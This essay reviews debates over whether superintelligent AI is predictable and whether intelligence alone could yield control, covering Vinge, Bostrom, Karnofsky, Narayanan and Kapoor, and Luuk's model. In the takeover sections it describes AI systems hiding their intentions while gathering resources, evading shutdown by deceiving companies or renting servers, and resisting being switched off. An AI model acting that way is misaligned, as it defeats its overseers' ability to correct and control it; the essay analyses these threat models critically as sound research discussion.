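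## Whether superhuman intelligence makes the future unpredictable

Growth models describe only how capable AI systems might become by a certain date. Vinge thought nobody could predict what those systems would do with their ability.

Vinge ran into the problem while writing fiction. His story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) is about a chimpanzee whose intelligence scientists have raised by linking its brain to a computer. He never wrote the important sequel, about the first human amplified in the same way. When he once tried something similar, the editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." This account appears in *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on Arbital, an online reference site for which Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote much of the material. By 1993 Vinge thought that other science-fiction writers had met the same obstacle, which he called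 "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations reached it in the near future.

Vinge stated his conclusion without spelling out the steps. A natural reconstruction is this:

1. People predict what someone will do by working out what they would do themselves, with the same aims and the same information.
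2. This works only if they can find the options the other person finds, and judge them as well.
3. A mind that thinks better than ours will often choose options that we would miss or misjudge.
4. So we cannot predict what such a mind will do.
5. Once such minds drive events, what happens depends on what they do.
6. So we cannot predict what happens.

The first step describes only one way of predicting. An insurance company forecasts how many of its customers will crash their cars next year without imagining itself in the place of any driver. The last step is also doubtful, because it assumes that unpredictable actions must have unpredictable results.

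### Actions and outcomes

For games, the fourth step can nearly be proved. Deep Blue was the IBM chess program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Anyone who could always predict its next move could have played as well as it did by making that move. Its programmers could not have beaten Kasparov themselves, so to build a program that could, they had to give up the ability to predict its every move. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* extends this argument to every domain too complicated for perfect play. This excludes noughts and crosses, where an ordinary adult already knows the best moves and a superintelligence could not find better ones.

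A reader of that entry objected that a person could predict Deep Blue exactly by working through its program on paper. That is true, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so someone checking one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search. The principle therefore concerns predictions that people can make in time to use. It also allows partial prediction. If a grandmaster loses a queen and can take the opponent's queen in return, a beginner can usually guess the next move.

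Yudkowsky mainly argues that people can be confident about where a better player's moves will lead even though they can't predict the moves. He calls this Vingean uncertainty and illustrates it with an imaginary chess opponent called RandomBlue. At each turn, you assign a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random with those probabilities. Your expectations about the next move are the same for both opponents, but you should expect to lose to Deep Blue and to have a much easier time against RandomBlue.

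Suppose that at every turn you see a 30% chance that your opponent will make a move you consider a blunder. Over forty turns, each opponent makes about twelve such moves. RandomBlue's are mostly real blunders, because it picks moves by chance. Deep Blue chose its twelve after comparing them with the alternatives, so most of them are probably good moves that you misjudged. A surprising move should therefore raise your hopes against RandomBlue but lower them against Deep Blue. You know how Deep Blue selects its moves, and that is enough to predict the result.

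Much of this confidence comes from facts about chess that may have no equivalent elsewhere. Everyone knew Deep Blue's goal, because its programmers had chosen it. The developers of current AI systems shape goals indirectly, through training, and cannot simply inspect a system to see what goals it has. Yudkowsky argues that outsiders could sometimes predict a good deal even if they didn't know a system's goal. Someone who found an alien machine could recognise superconducting cables as an efficient way to carry electricity without knowing what the electricity was for. Energy and some other resources are useful for almost any goal, an idea that AI researchers call instrumental convergence. This gives some reason to expect that a superintelligence would acquire energy and computing power, but it doesn't establish how much the superintelligence would acquire or whether it would take them from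 people.

Chess players can also measure an advantage. Their ratings come from the results of many games, and a player rated 800 points above an opponent should score about 99%. Another test of the difference in skill is to have the stronger player start without some pieces. Nobody has a comparable record of wars or elections against a superintelligence, so we cannot estimate its probability of winning just from knowing that it is far more intelligent.

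The rules of chess are fixed, so Kasparov could not unplug his computer opponent or ask other grandmasters for help. In conflicts outside games, both sides can do things like this, and a move that no analyst had considered may decide the outcome.

The prediction also depends on the advantage being one-sided. A beginner watching two chess programs that are both far stronger than she is can't say which will win unless she has seen their ratings. Similarly, if many AI systems had conflicting goals, we couldn't tell which would succeed just from knowing that each was very good at achieving its own. Even someone who is certain that Deep Blue will win can't predict most of the final position, such as which pawns will still be on the board. Asking what a superintelligence would do to humanity is more like asking about those pawns than asking who will win.

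### Whether people could understand such minds

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied, as Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Hanson's own comment argued against the claim that minds beyond ours would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish.

Hanson argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract understanding. People can think abstractly and have whole sciences of mind, from computer science to the study of animal behaviour, and he thought this was enough to understand a great deal about minds much more capable than ours. He accepted that the most competitive new minds might call for concepts that nobody has yet, but he saw little reason to doubt that people could develop those concepts or learn them from someone else. He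 expected the future to become gradually harder to predict with distance, as it always has, rather than to be hidden behind Vinge's wall.

*Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) preserves the open debate that followed. Hal Finney doubted that the comparison worked even for insects. Butterflies avoid large animals, and so correctly predict that people may try to catch them. Lice, fleas and cockroaches thrive alongside humans. These insects know nothing about human politics, but their instincts suit the part of human behaviour that affects them. Finney suggested that people might predict superhuman minds in the same limited way. But insects acquired those instincts through natural selection, in which very many individuals with worse instincts died, and people would want to get their predictions right the first time.

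Damien Sullivan, another participant, pointed out that people already live with things too complex for any one mind. He had heard that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747, yet companies build them. This supports Hanson's view that groups can understand what individuals can't. It also shows that people can predict things they don't understand, since passengers who know nothing about jet engines can plan their journeys months ahead.

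In *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), Vinding developed Hanson's reply into a general objection to comparing people with chimpanzees. He argues that humans went from no symbolic language to a science of physics, and that no one can repeat that first step from nothing to something. Physicists already predict the movements of the planets very accurately, so a superintelligence could improve those predictions only slightly. Biologists already have the theory of natural selection, and refining it further is unlikely to matter as much as discovering it did.

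Vinding also quotes the writer Ramez Naam on an extreme case, a computer built around a star to use its energy. Naam said he could describe mathematically how much computing it could do in the star's lifetime. Several such computers could not exchange messages faster than light. The nearest star to the Sun is 4.2 light years away, so a question sent there would get no answer for almost eight and a half years. Naam also expected competition inside such a computer, because its resources would be vast but finite. Game theory and evolutionary theory would then apply to the competing patterns of information, some of which might be parasites on others.

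Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist who commented on Vinge for Hanson, added limits from the theory of computation. No machine can copy an unknown quantum state perfectly, and neither ordinary nor quantum computers can solve some problems efficiently. Physicists proved the limit on copying in 1982 from facts they had known since the 1920s, so he expected people to discover more limits without first building the machines. He also pointed out that useful predictions don't have to be certain. Nobody could be sure before the 1996 American election that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence justified giving Clinton a very high probability.

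These limits exclude many possible futures, but few of the ones people worried about. We can't work out what a star-sized computer would calculate from its capacity, and the speed of light is compatible with both human extinction and human prosperity. Nielsen himself wasn't sure how much we could say about future political and economic institutions. Economics comes closer to what people want to know, but its answers are less definite. Vinding thinks that what we know about economic growth makes a sudden takeoff by a single AI unlikely. Economists who have since modelled AI research disagree about whether it would accelerate explosively, mainly because nobody has measured the returns to research well.

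As Nielsen mentioned, understanding something is also different from being able to predict it. A physicist in 1900 could have learned how a transistor works from a few weeks of lessons, but none predicted it. Vinding thinks early humans probably had about the same potential as we do to learn science, and lacked only a culture that could teach it to them. If so, people with brains like ours spent most of their history without the concepts they would have needed to imagine the present. We could be equally unable to imagine the future if enough important concepts are still undiscovered, and there is no way to count those in advance.

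In his reply, Vinge reduced his position to two claims: that another few years of technical progress could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence, and that progress would then be "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He said he liked to speculate about the world afterwards, usually after admitting that he had no business doing so. Hanson gave up and complained that Vinge seemed to mean only that superhuman minds would bring big changes. Vinge still expected the change to be about as large as the difference between a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, and a human. But "less understandable" is a much weaker claim than the opaque wall, and most of his critics could have accepted it. It implies that forecasts will get worse, but not that people should stop making them.

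### What follows from not knowing

Bostrom objected to the stronger claim in 1998. He argued that if people could know nothing about the world after the singularity, they could not know whether their actions now would make it better or worse, and so would have no reason to try to improve it.

In his March 2023 essay *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen observed that nearly all living Americans have known only American dominance, relative physical safety and an absence of truly radical technological change. He thought AI would end this unusual period. He argued that nobody could foresee the effects of AI, just as nobody at the beginning of printing had foreseen what it would do to the world. He therefore recommended agnosticism and treated every specific scenario as unlikely, including the one where AI kills everyone. He thought people who argued themselves step by step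 into expecting extinction were relying on an ability to predict that nobody has. He supported work on AI safety but wanted AI development to go ahead.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because nobody has any idea how a situation could go, it will be fine. Alexander said that people had made the same mistake for years about when advanced AI would arrive. They had no idea when, so they assumed it was far away, and then AI progressed faster after 2017 than most of them expected.

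Cowen's argument was better than that, because he concluded only that each specific scenario was improbable, not that AI would be fine. But whether "AI kills everyone" counts as a specific scenario depends on how one divides up the future. Suppose someone lists a hundred equally likely futures. Each has a probability of only 1%, but if humans lose control in thirty of them, through thirty different chains of events, the probability of losing control is 30%. Someone who divided up the same futures differently, and again treated the items on the list as equally likely, could get another figure, and ignorance alone gives us no reason to prefer one list to the other.

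Estimates of AI risk based on history depend on which events one counts. Alexander pointed out that one can count major inventions, none of which has wiped out humanity, or the times a more intelligent human species appeared and its predecessor died out. The first count suggests a risk near zero and the second a risk near one. Choosing the second already assumes much of the argument from human dominance, because it treats AI as a new species and intelligence as the cause of the earlier extinctions.

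Uncertainty about AI counts against being nearly sure of either disaster or safety. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* observed that if people were radically uncertain about how safe AI is, the optimists would be more pessimistic and the pessimists more optimistic. Uncertainty does not settle whether to delay AI. Extinction is permanent, while a delay can be ended, so there is a case for caution. But Cowen's agnosticism also applies to delay, since nobody knows what rival countries would do in the meantime.

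Critics of people who predict extinction often ask how anyone can foresee that a superintelligence would kill us all if nobody can foresee what it would do. The objection is fair against someone who accepts Vinge's opaque wall. Yudkowsky was open to a similar objection in 1998, though he predicted a good outcome. In his comment for Hanson, he said that the question of what life would be like after the singularity had no answer, but he answered "Yes" to the question of whether the singularity would be good.

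He later rejected the idea that people can know nothing about minds smarter than theirs, and he and Nate Soares argue against it in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They don't claim to know when a superintelligence will arrive or how it would kill people, but they think the final result is easier to predict than the route to it, just as it is easier to predict that a much stronger chess player will win than to predict the moves.

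One can consistently say that a superintelligence's actions are unpredictable and that it would cause human extinction, because an outcome can be predictable even when the steps leading to it are not. A common illustration is an ice cube in a glass of hot water. Nobody can predict the path of each molecule, but everybody can predict that the ice will melt, because almost all the possible arrangements of the molecules at that temperature are liquid. Predicting extinction in this way requires a similar claim about goals, that almost all the goals a superintelligence might have would result in human extinction if pursued. Physicists can justify the claim about ice by counting arrangements, but nobody can justify the claim about goals this way, because nobody knows how likely AI training is to produce each goal.

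Bostrom's 1998 comment shows how much the forecast depends on that premise. He also thought that a superintelligence would shape the world according to its values, so anyone who knew those values could roughly predict the result. But he expected it to have its makers' values unless they made a serious mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to fail to give a superintelligence their values, so they reach a very different forecast by similar reasoning.

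### Limits on the machine's own foresight

A superintelligence would have to make predictions too. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of everything in it. Nothing, past or future, would be uncertain to it. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, published by the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that no physical mind, however intelligent, could come close to this.

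Their reason is chaos. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If a measurement starts with an error of ε, and errors double every τ days, then the error after t days is

ε·2^(t/τ)

Once the error is large enough, a forecast is no better than general background knowledge, and the time this takes is the prediction horizon. For the weather it is about ten days. After that, Heninger and Johnson say, the best simulations do worse than a guess based on the historical climate of the place. If E is the largest error that still leaves a forecast useful, the horizon is

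T = τ·log₂(E/ε)

Better measurements extend a forecast only slightly, because its range grows with the logarithm of their accuracy. If errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate allow about ten more doublings, which adds 20 days. Measurements a million times more accurate add about 40 days, and a billion times about 60. A superintelligence with instruments far beyond ours could forecast the weather for next month, but not for next year. Even this overstates the gain, because in the real atmosphere errors in small features grow faster than errors in large ones.

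Heninger (2023) calculated the same effect for pinball. Each time the ball hits one of the disks on the table, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom has grown about 244 million times (5¹²) and is as large as the disks. Measuring the ball's position a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by only four or five bounces, and quantum mechanics limits how precise the measurement can be.

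Chaotic systems can still be partly predictable. Nobody can forecast the weather in Paris on a particular day next July, but July there will be warmer than January. Many chaotic systems have predictable long-run statistics like this, and a superintelligence might find patterns in them that people have missed. In others, the statistics also change unpredictably. Heninger and Johnson think that some important aspects of human behaviour are probably unpredictable too, which would make people harder to manipulate. Their evidence is that single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, though they say that nobody yet knows whether this chaos affects the brain as a whole.

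They also observe that a task can leave little room to improve on human ability, either because it is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly or because it is so hard that nobody can do it well. But even a small improvement can decide a contest. Vinding cites an estimate that perfect chess would be worth a rating of about 3,600, only around 700 points above the best rating any human has achieved, while the best human is more than 2,500 points above a beginner. People have therefore covered most of the distance from beginner to perfect play, but a player 700 points behind would still score less than 2% of the available points against the stronger player.

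*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects more broadly that the argument from chaos proves too much, since people can't predict chaotic systems either but have still built cities and travelled to the Moon. Showing that a superintelligence could do little more would require showing that people have already found almost all the regularities in the world that are worth finding, and continued scientific progress suggests that they haven't.

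An agent that can act also needs much less foresight than one that only watches. A commenter on Heninger's *Superintelligence is not omniscience* (LessWrong, 2023) pointed out that people cope with the weather mostly by preparing for whatever comes. A good pinball player likewise tries to keep the ball where the flippers can control it. Another commenter, on Heninger's *You can't predict a game of pinball* (2023), thought control usually works this way, because it is foolish to get into situations that take genius to escape. Some chaotic systems even become predictable with the right interference. A double pendulum, one rod hanging from the end of another, normally swings chaotically, but fast enough vibration can hold it upright.

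Suppose again that errors double every two days, but that an agent measures the system and corrects it every day. An error grows by a factor of only about 1.4 between corrections, so the agent can keep the system close to its target for years by forecasting only a day ahead. Forecasting the same system a year ahead without correcting it would require an initial error about 10^55 times smaller than the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful.

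However, the corrections have to continue because, as several of Heninger's readers noted, a chaotic system drifts from its target once an agent loses contact with it. One of them suggested that if human minds are chaotic enough, a stay in the countryside might clear an AI's influence. Opponents with fast feedback could undo small pushes, and they could become harder to predict by basing some decisions on random numbers. So an AI could control events it can't predict, but only while it has sensors and some means of acting, and its opponents can't cut off either.

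## Arguments over whether intelligence is enough for control

An AI system begins with the means of acting that people give it, such as a chat window, software tools or an account on a company's servers. The second premise of the argument from human dominance attributes human control over other apes to intelligence, which implies that a sufficiently intelligent system could use these means to get everything else that control requires. If human control came mainly from something else, a machine could be far more intelligent than any person and still have very little power.

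### From cognitive skills to control

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave the standard account of how intelligence leads to power. He wrote that humans dominate the Earth because their brains have slightly more abilities than those of other animals. These abilities let people pass on what they learn, so knowledge and technology build up over generations. His account therefore treats tools as a product of intelligence.

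He then named six tasks at which an AI might far outdo everyone else, and called such superiority a "cognitive superpower". Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, summarises the six in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). Such an AI could design better AI systems, break into software around the world, manipulate people, make large amounts of money, plan better than people, and invent weapons that are cheap, quick to build and strong enough to defeat armies.

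Bostrom thought one of these abilities might be enough to start with, because a system that was superb at designing AI could give itself the others. In his scenario, the system improves itself, hides its intentions while it collects resources, and acts openly only when nobody can stop it. Planning matters most while the system is hiding its intentions, since a good enough planner would not attempt a takeover that people could detect and prevent.

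Bostrom defines his superpowers in terms of success, so a system with a hacking superpower can, by definition, break into the computers that matter. His list shows that a system with all six superpowers could take control, but not that more intelligence would supply them. Weapons research, for example, takes laboratories and materials as well as ideas.

### Many copies of a human-level system

Karnofsky argued that even AI systems no more capable than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. He used "defeat" to mean killing, enslaving or imprisoning everyone.

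Karnofsky's argument relies on the fact that training an AI system takes far more computing than running it. If training a system takes as much computing as running one copy for 300 million years, the company that trained it can use that much computing to run 300 million copies for one year. Karnofsky took estimates of both amounts from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He supposed that the first system able to do anything a person can do from a computer would arrive around 2036, and found that its makers could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, more than a hundred times the active and reserve strength of the US armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more chips, and find ways to run more copies on each chip, until there were billions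 of them.

This reaches the conclusion of the argument from human dominance without its second premise, since the copies are no more intelligent than the people they defeat. They win through numbers and resources. But numbers help only when combined with ability. Chickens outnumber people by about three to one and do not threaten human control.

Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge, fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. The comparison answers the objection that AI systems have no bodies, because these people couldn't touch anything on Earth either. They would have to recruit allies, earn money and operate machines remotely. The comparison leaves out an advantage humans have over AI, which is that the servers are on Earth and people can switch them off. Karnofsky replies that a large population of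 AIs could probably find somewhere safe from shutdown, for instance by persuading people to rent servers for them or by making a company believe its AIs were working hard for it.

He also says that he is assuming the copies work together against humanity. This assumption matters because if some copies stayed loyal, they could give people highly skilled help in finding the others, and humanity would no longer face all of them. Critics suggest that competing AI systems would keep one another in check, but he answers that this wouldn't help if AIs in general had different goals from humans and were willing to coordinate.

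*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that anyone could manage hundreds of millions of new workers who all arrived within about a year. It also doubts that they would be useful outside the few sectors that can absorb so many knowledge workers. But it still considers an AI takeover plausible, and doesn't think Karnofsky's conclusion needs such large numbers.

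### Motive and means

The best-known objection to fears of AI takeover is that a machine could be intelligent without being inclined to dominate. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal, and that the goal has to come from somewhere else. Humans are both intelligent and inclined to dominate, he argued, because they evolved through competition, and engineers don't have to build machines that way. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the same argument in *Scientific American* in 2019, writing that intelligence no more creates a drive to dominate than horns do.

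Russell answered LeCun in an online debate that year with the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It has no goal of dominating anyone, but it can't fetch coffee if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. LeCun replied that people clever enough to build such a machine would not be foolish enough to give it such a simple goal without safeguards. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) take a position between the two in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They agree with Russell that a system could cause a catastrophe without any hostility, because more resources and freedom of action help with many tasks. But whether a system seeks them, they add, depends on its goals and constraints, so a capable AI would not necessarily seek power.

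This part of the debate is about whether a superintelligence would want control, while the second premise is about whether it could take control. A superintelligence with no drive to dominate might still be able to take control if a person ordered it to, and wanting control would not guarantee a way to get it. Karnofsky sets motive aside and considers only whether AI would have the means.

Pinker also raised an objection about means, arguing that people gain knowledge by testing explanations against reality and that running an algorithm faster can't replace the tests. David Chapman, a former AI researcher, also questioned the means in *Better without AI* (2023). He argued that superintelligence should frighten us only to the extent that it gives a machine superpowers, and that writers on AI risk rarely say which powers it would give or how. They often point instead to humans' power over chimpanzees.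 Chapman answered that for most of their history, people with brains like ours had little more power than chimpanzees, and that their power grew later, as culture accumulated.

It is unfair to demand details of every method a superintelligence might use, since a chimpanzee could not have described a rifle before hunters used one against it. But someone could defend any claimed power this way, however far-fetched, so people who use this argument need independent evidence that a large difference in intelligence usually brings a large difference in power.

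### Power in tools and institutions

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case against the second premise. They argue that intelligence is too poorly defined to compare species on one scale, and that what matters is power, the ability to change one's environment. Modern people differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but their knowledge, tools and technology enable them to change the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore conclude that technology makes humans powerful.

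Their comparison holds human brains nearly constant while technology changes, so it can show only the effect of technology. Seeing the effect of ability would require giving different minds the same technology. Yudkowsky made that comparison in his reply to Chollet, where he argued that a chimpanzee surrounded by human books and tools doesn't become a scientist. So technology may explain why people are more powerful than their ancestors, while some feature of human minds or social life explains why people have the technology and chimpanzees don't.

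The argument about AI itself doesn't depend on that history. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely. They distinguish two steps, from capability to power and from power to loss of control, and think people can block the first. An organisation can audit a system before using it, monitor it, give it only the access each task needs, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold. They also expect organisations to trust a system with important decisions only after it has done well on less important ones. They leave out military AI, which is a large omission in an argument about whether AI could overpower people.

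They also deny that AI is more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people working with AI. Chess is an exception, because a person paired with a chess program can hardly do better than follow its advice. They attribute this to speed, which they think matters in few real tasks. Where it does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build automatic tools for the fast parts and keep people in charge of the whole. In many other fields, they think chance limits performance and people are already close to that limit. They therefore predict that AI will not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

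The second prediction covers only persuading people to act against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that some tests of AI persuasion measure only whether people believe a claim at the end of a conversation, when they lose nothing by believing it. In other tests, researchers ask people to give a £20 bonus to charity, which many do willingly. Neither kind of test measures whether an AI could persuade an engineer to hand over a password and lose her job.

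The comparison between AI alone and people with AI also assumes that people's AI systems work for them. In Karnofsky's scenario, the systems that people rely on for defence may be helping the attackers. People would then have only their own abilities, and their AI systems might also give them bad advice.

### Alexander's reply and the later exchange

Scott Alexander answered Narayanan and Kapoor in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The AI Futures Project had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and soon become superintelligent.

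Alexander thinks that intelligence can be hard to define and still matter. He cites a joke paper from 2017 that applies the usual objections to superintelligence to argue that no machine could be larger than a human. A long, thin snake may be larger or smaller than a person depending on how one measures, but a jumbo jet is larger on any sensible measure. Similarly, nobody can say whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew. This is a good answer to the claim that comparisons between species are meaningless. It gives less support to the second premise, because someone can agree that Mozart was cleverer than a tree shrew and still doubt that cleverness alone gave him any power over it.

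Alexander also sees no reason why performance should peak at the human level. His example is forecasting, which seemed to reach its limit several times before improving again. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock began research that identified "superforecasters", who did better than the experts of the day, and later teams and statistical methods did better than individual superforecasters. Alexander concedes that forecasting may be closer to its limit than most fields. His history also partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, whose prediction allows people to use tools, because most of these improvements came from methods that people adopted.

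Alexander borrows the computer scientist James Mickens's distinction between opponents who are the Mossad, Israel's intelligence agency, and opponents who are not. A good password stops ordinary criminals, but nothing an individual can do will stop the Mossad. Alexander expects a hostile superintelligence to be like the Mossad, so he would rather make sure it isn't hostile than rely on safeguards. But the Mossad has a state's budget, agents and legal protection as well as clever staff. The analogy works for a superintelligence that already has comparable resources, but it leaves open the original question of whether intelligence would be enough to get them.

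Alexander's evidence about how people adopt AI is more relevant to that question. Narayanan and Kapoor base their confidence partly on cautious institutions, such as hospitals that take years to approve a prediction tool. Alexander replies that the least cautious users determine how quickly AI is adopted. One study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals' involvement. These doctors still make the final decision, so the figure isn't evidence that AI controls medicine, but it does show that a system can gain influence without going through the approvals meant to limit it.

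That kind of influence could give an AI control without hacking or weapons. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, discusses an interview in which Narayanan described a future where chief executives could leave most or all of their big decisions to AI. An executive who can still overrule the AI formally keeps control, but if nobody in the company understands the business well enough to overrule it sensibly, most of the real power to decide has moved to the AI. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute makes a more general argument in his paper *Control Inversion*, quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 435*. He argues that a tool gives its user power, but that AI will increasingly "absorb power" instead as it becomes more intelligent and autonomous. Sienicki and Sienicki count handing over decisions as permanent disempowerment only if people also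 lose any realistic way to take them back.

*Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, published in the magazine Asterisk in November 2025, presents an attempt by Kapoor, Narayanan and three of the people behind *AI 2027* to find points of agreement. They still disagreed widely about the coming decade, in which the *AI 2027* group thought even superintelligence and factories that build with single molecules were possible. But an AI-generated abstract of the article lists some substantial shared conclusions: nobody has solved alignment, developers can't rely on training alone for safety, and AI should not control critical systems on its own. If both camps do accept the last of these, they think the access people give AI matters a great deal. They disagree about whether people could keep withholding that access.

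*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, argues that even if the effects of AI arrive gradually at first, it doesn't follow that AI resembles earlier technologies or that people can control it by the same methods. That is right, but an unusual technology might still be controllable by ordinary means.

### A model that separates intelligence, knowledge and control

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) tries to make the disagreement precise. He uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean how well a system picks correct hypotheses when it has the same knowledge and computing power as its rivals. By "knowledge" he means the tested facts the system can use. By "control" he means the actions it can carry out with its current permissions, tools and physical access, so the term is closer to "access" than to power over others.

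Luuk illustrates the difference with Archimedes, who was probably as gifted as Einstein but could not have discovered relativity, because he lacked algebraic notation, centuries of astronomical observations and the experiments that prompted the theory. At the other extreme, rulers of ordinary ability who inherit an autocratic state can do enormous harm with little understanding of anything. Luuk combines the three quantities, each scored from 0 to 1, in one expression for a system's effect on the world:

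I·K·C + K·C + C

The first term represents new discoveries, the second the use of known procedures, and the third the effect of access alone. If K = 1 and C = 0.5, raising I from 0 to 1 increases the total from 1 to 1.5. Doubling C doubles the total. No increase in intelligence can raise the total by more than half, because C multiplies every term and two of the three terms don't contain I. The expression therefore assumes the conclusion that access matters more. Luuk says he means it as an accounting device, not a measured law.

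It also describes a single moment, whereas Bostrom claims that intelligence brings more knowledge and access over time. Luuk addresses this with a chain of conditions that would together be sufficient for a rapid catastrophe: a superintelligent system exists, it already has the knowledge it needs or learns it quickly, it quickly turns that knowledge into decisive access, and it uses what it has gained to do harm. He treats the last condition, which concerns motive, separately and concentrates on whether the system could learn and gain access fast enough.

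#### The speed-up from choosing better hypotheses

In the model, a researcher faces a pool of hypotheses and tests them one at a time. With probability b, the researcher picks the best one available. Otherwise the choice is random. If a share s of the pool is productive, the chance that the next test succeeds is

b + (1 − b)·s

A researcher with a higher b, written b₁, then finds productive hypotheses faster than one with a lower b, written b₂, by a factor of

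[b₁ + (1 − b₁)·s] / [b₂ + (1 − b₂)·s]

Suppose one hypothesis in ten is productive. A superintelligent researcher that picks the best one 90% of the time, and otherwise picks at random, succeeds on 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91 of its tests. An ordinary researcher who picks the best one 10% of the time succeeds on 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. The superintelligent researcher is 0.91/0.19, or about 4.8, times faster. If half the hypotheses are productive, it is only about 1.7 times faster, because random choices often succeed. If one in a hundred is productive, it is about 8.3 times faster. However rare productive hypotheses become, the advantage never exceeds b₁/b₂, the ratio of the rates at which the two researchers pick the best hypothesis, which here is 9.

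Luuk then simulated the search. Each simulated world had 100 real hypotheses, some of which a researcher could test only after confirming others, and most worlds also had useless hypotheses. He ran each of six scenarios 100 times at five levels of researcher skill and recorded how long each researcher took to make all the progress available. In two scenarios, ten of the most important hypotheses required an approval that made the test take longer.

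| Scenario | Known at start | Useless per real hypothesis | Time per test | Approvals | Time, b = 0.1 | Time, b = 0.9 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting the dots | 70% | 0 | 1 | none | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Disaster waiting to happen | 70% | 3 | 1 | none | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital | 10% | 9 | 1 | none | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital with approvals | 10% | 9 | 1 | 20 times longer | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
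| Physical | 10% | 9 | 100 | none | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical with approvals | 10% | 9 | 100 | 5 times longer | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

In Luuk's physical scenario, if one unit of time is a day, each test takes a hundred days. The ordinary researcher then needs about 24 years, the superintelligent one about 2.7, and even one that always chooses perfectly needs almost 2.5. These delays rule out a takeover within weeks that depends on new physical inventions, but doing 24 years of research in under three could still give a company or an AI system a large lead. Luuk agrees that the delay largely disappears in purely digital work. If each test takes an hour, the superintelligent researcher in the digital scenario would finish in half a day.

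Luuk concludes that approvals hold back a superintelligent system disproportionately, which is true in relative terms. In the digital scenario, approvals make the superintelligent researcher almost five times slower and the ordinary researcher only 1.6 times slower. But the absolute delay is smaller for the superintelligent researcher, at about 41 units of time compared with about 56, and it still finishes in roughly a third of the ordinary researcher's time.

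#### What the model assumes

The limit of 9 depends on the assumed skill of the ordinary researcher, b₂. Nobody has measured how often scientists pick the best available hypothesis. If b₂ were 0.01, the limit would be 90. In Luuk's own simulations, the superintelligent researcher was 77 times faster than an almost random one (b = 0.0009) in the digital scenario and 82 times faster in the physical one.

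Skill may also depend on the problem. People might often choose well among ways to improve a battery but almost never among theories of a kind they have barely begun to understand. For a chimpanzee trying to build a rocket, b₂ is presumably zero. If so, the advantage grows without limit as good hypotheses become rarer. With b₁ = 0.9 and one productive hypothesis in a thousand, it is about 900. Luuk's limit applies only when b₂ is above zero, so it has little bearing on gaps as large as the one between humans and other apes.

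Luuk also assumes that all researchers choose from the same pool. The best any of them can do is pick correctly every time, so a better mind can't think of a hypothesis nobody else would have considered, or find a theory that makes fifty experiments unnecessary. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to infer a great deal from very little evidence. Luuk replies that physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but confirmed it only in 2012. That supports his claim that tests take time, but a system doesn't always need proof before acting on a good prediction.

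Luuk calls the fixed time per test his model's strongest structural assumption. Researchers often invent instruments that make later experiments faster, and he admits that the simulation leaves this out. Ten successive tests of 100 days each take 1,000 days, but if each test makes the next one 20% shorter, they take about 446. He answers that someone must test the new instruments too, which limits the gain but doesn't remove it.

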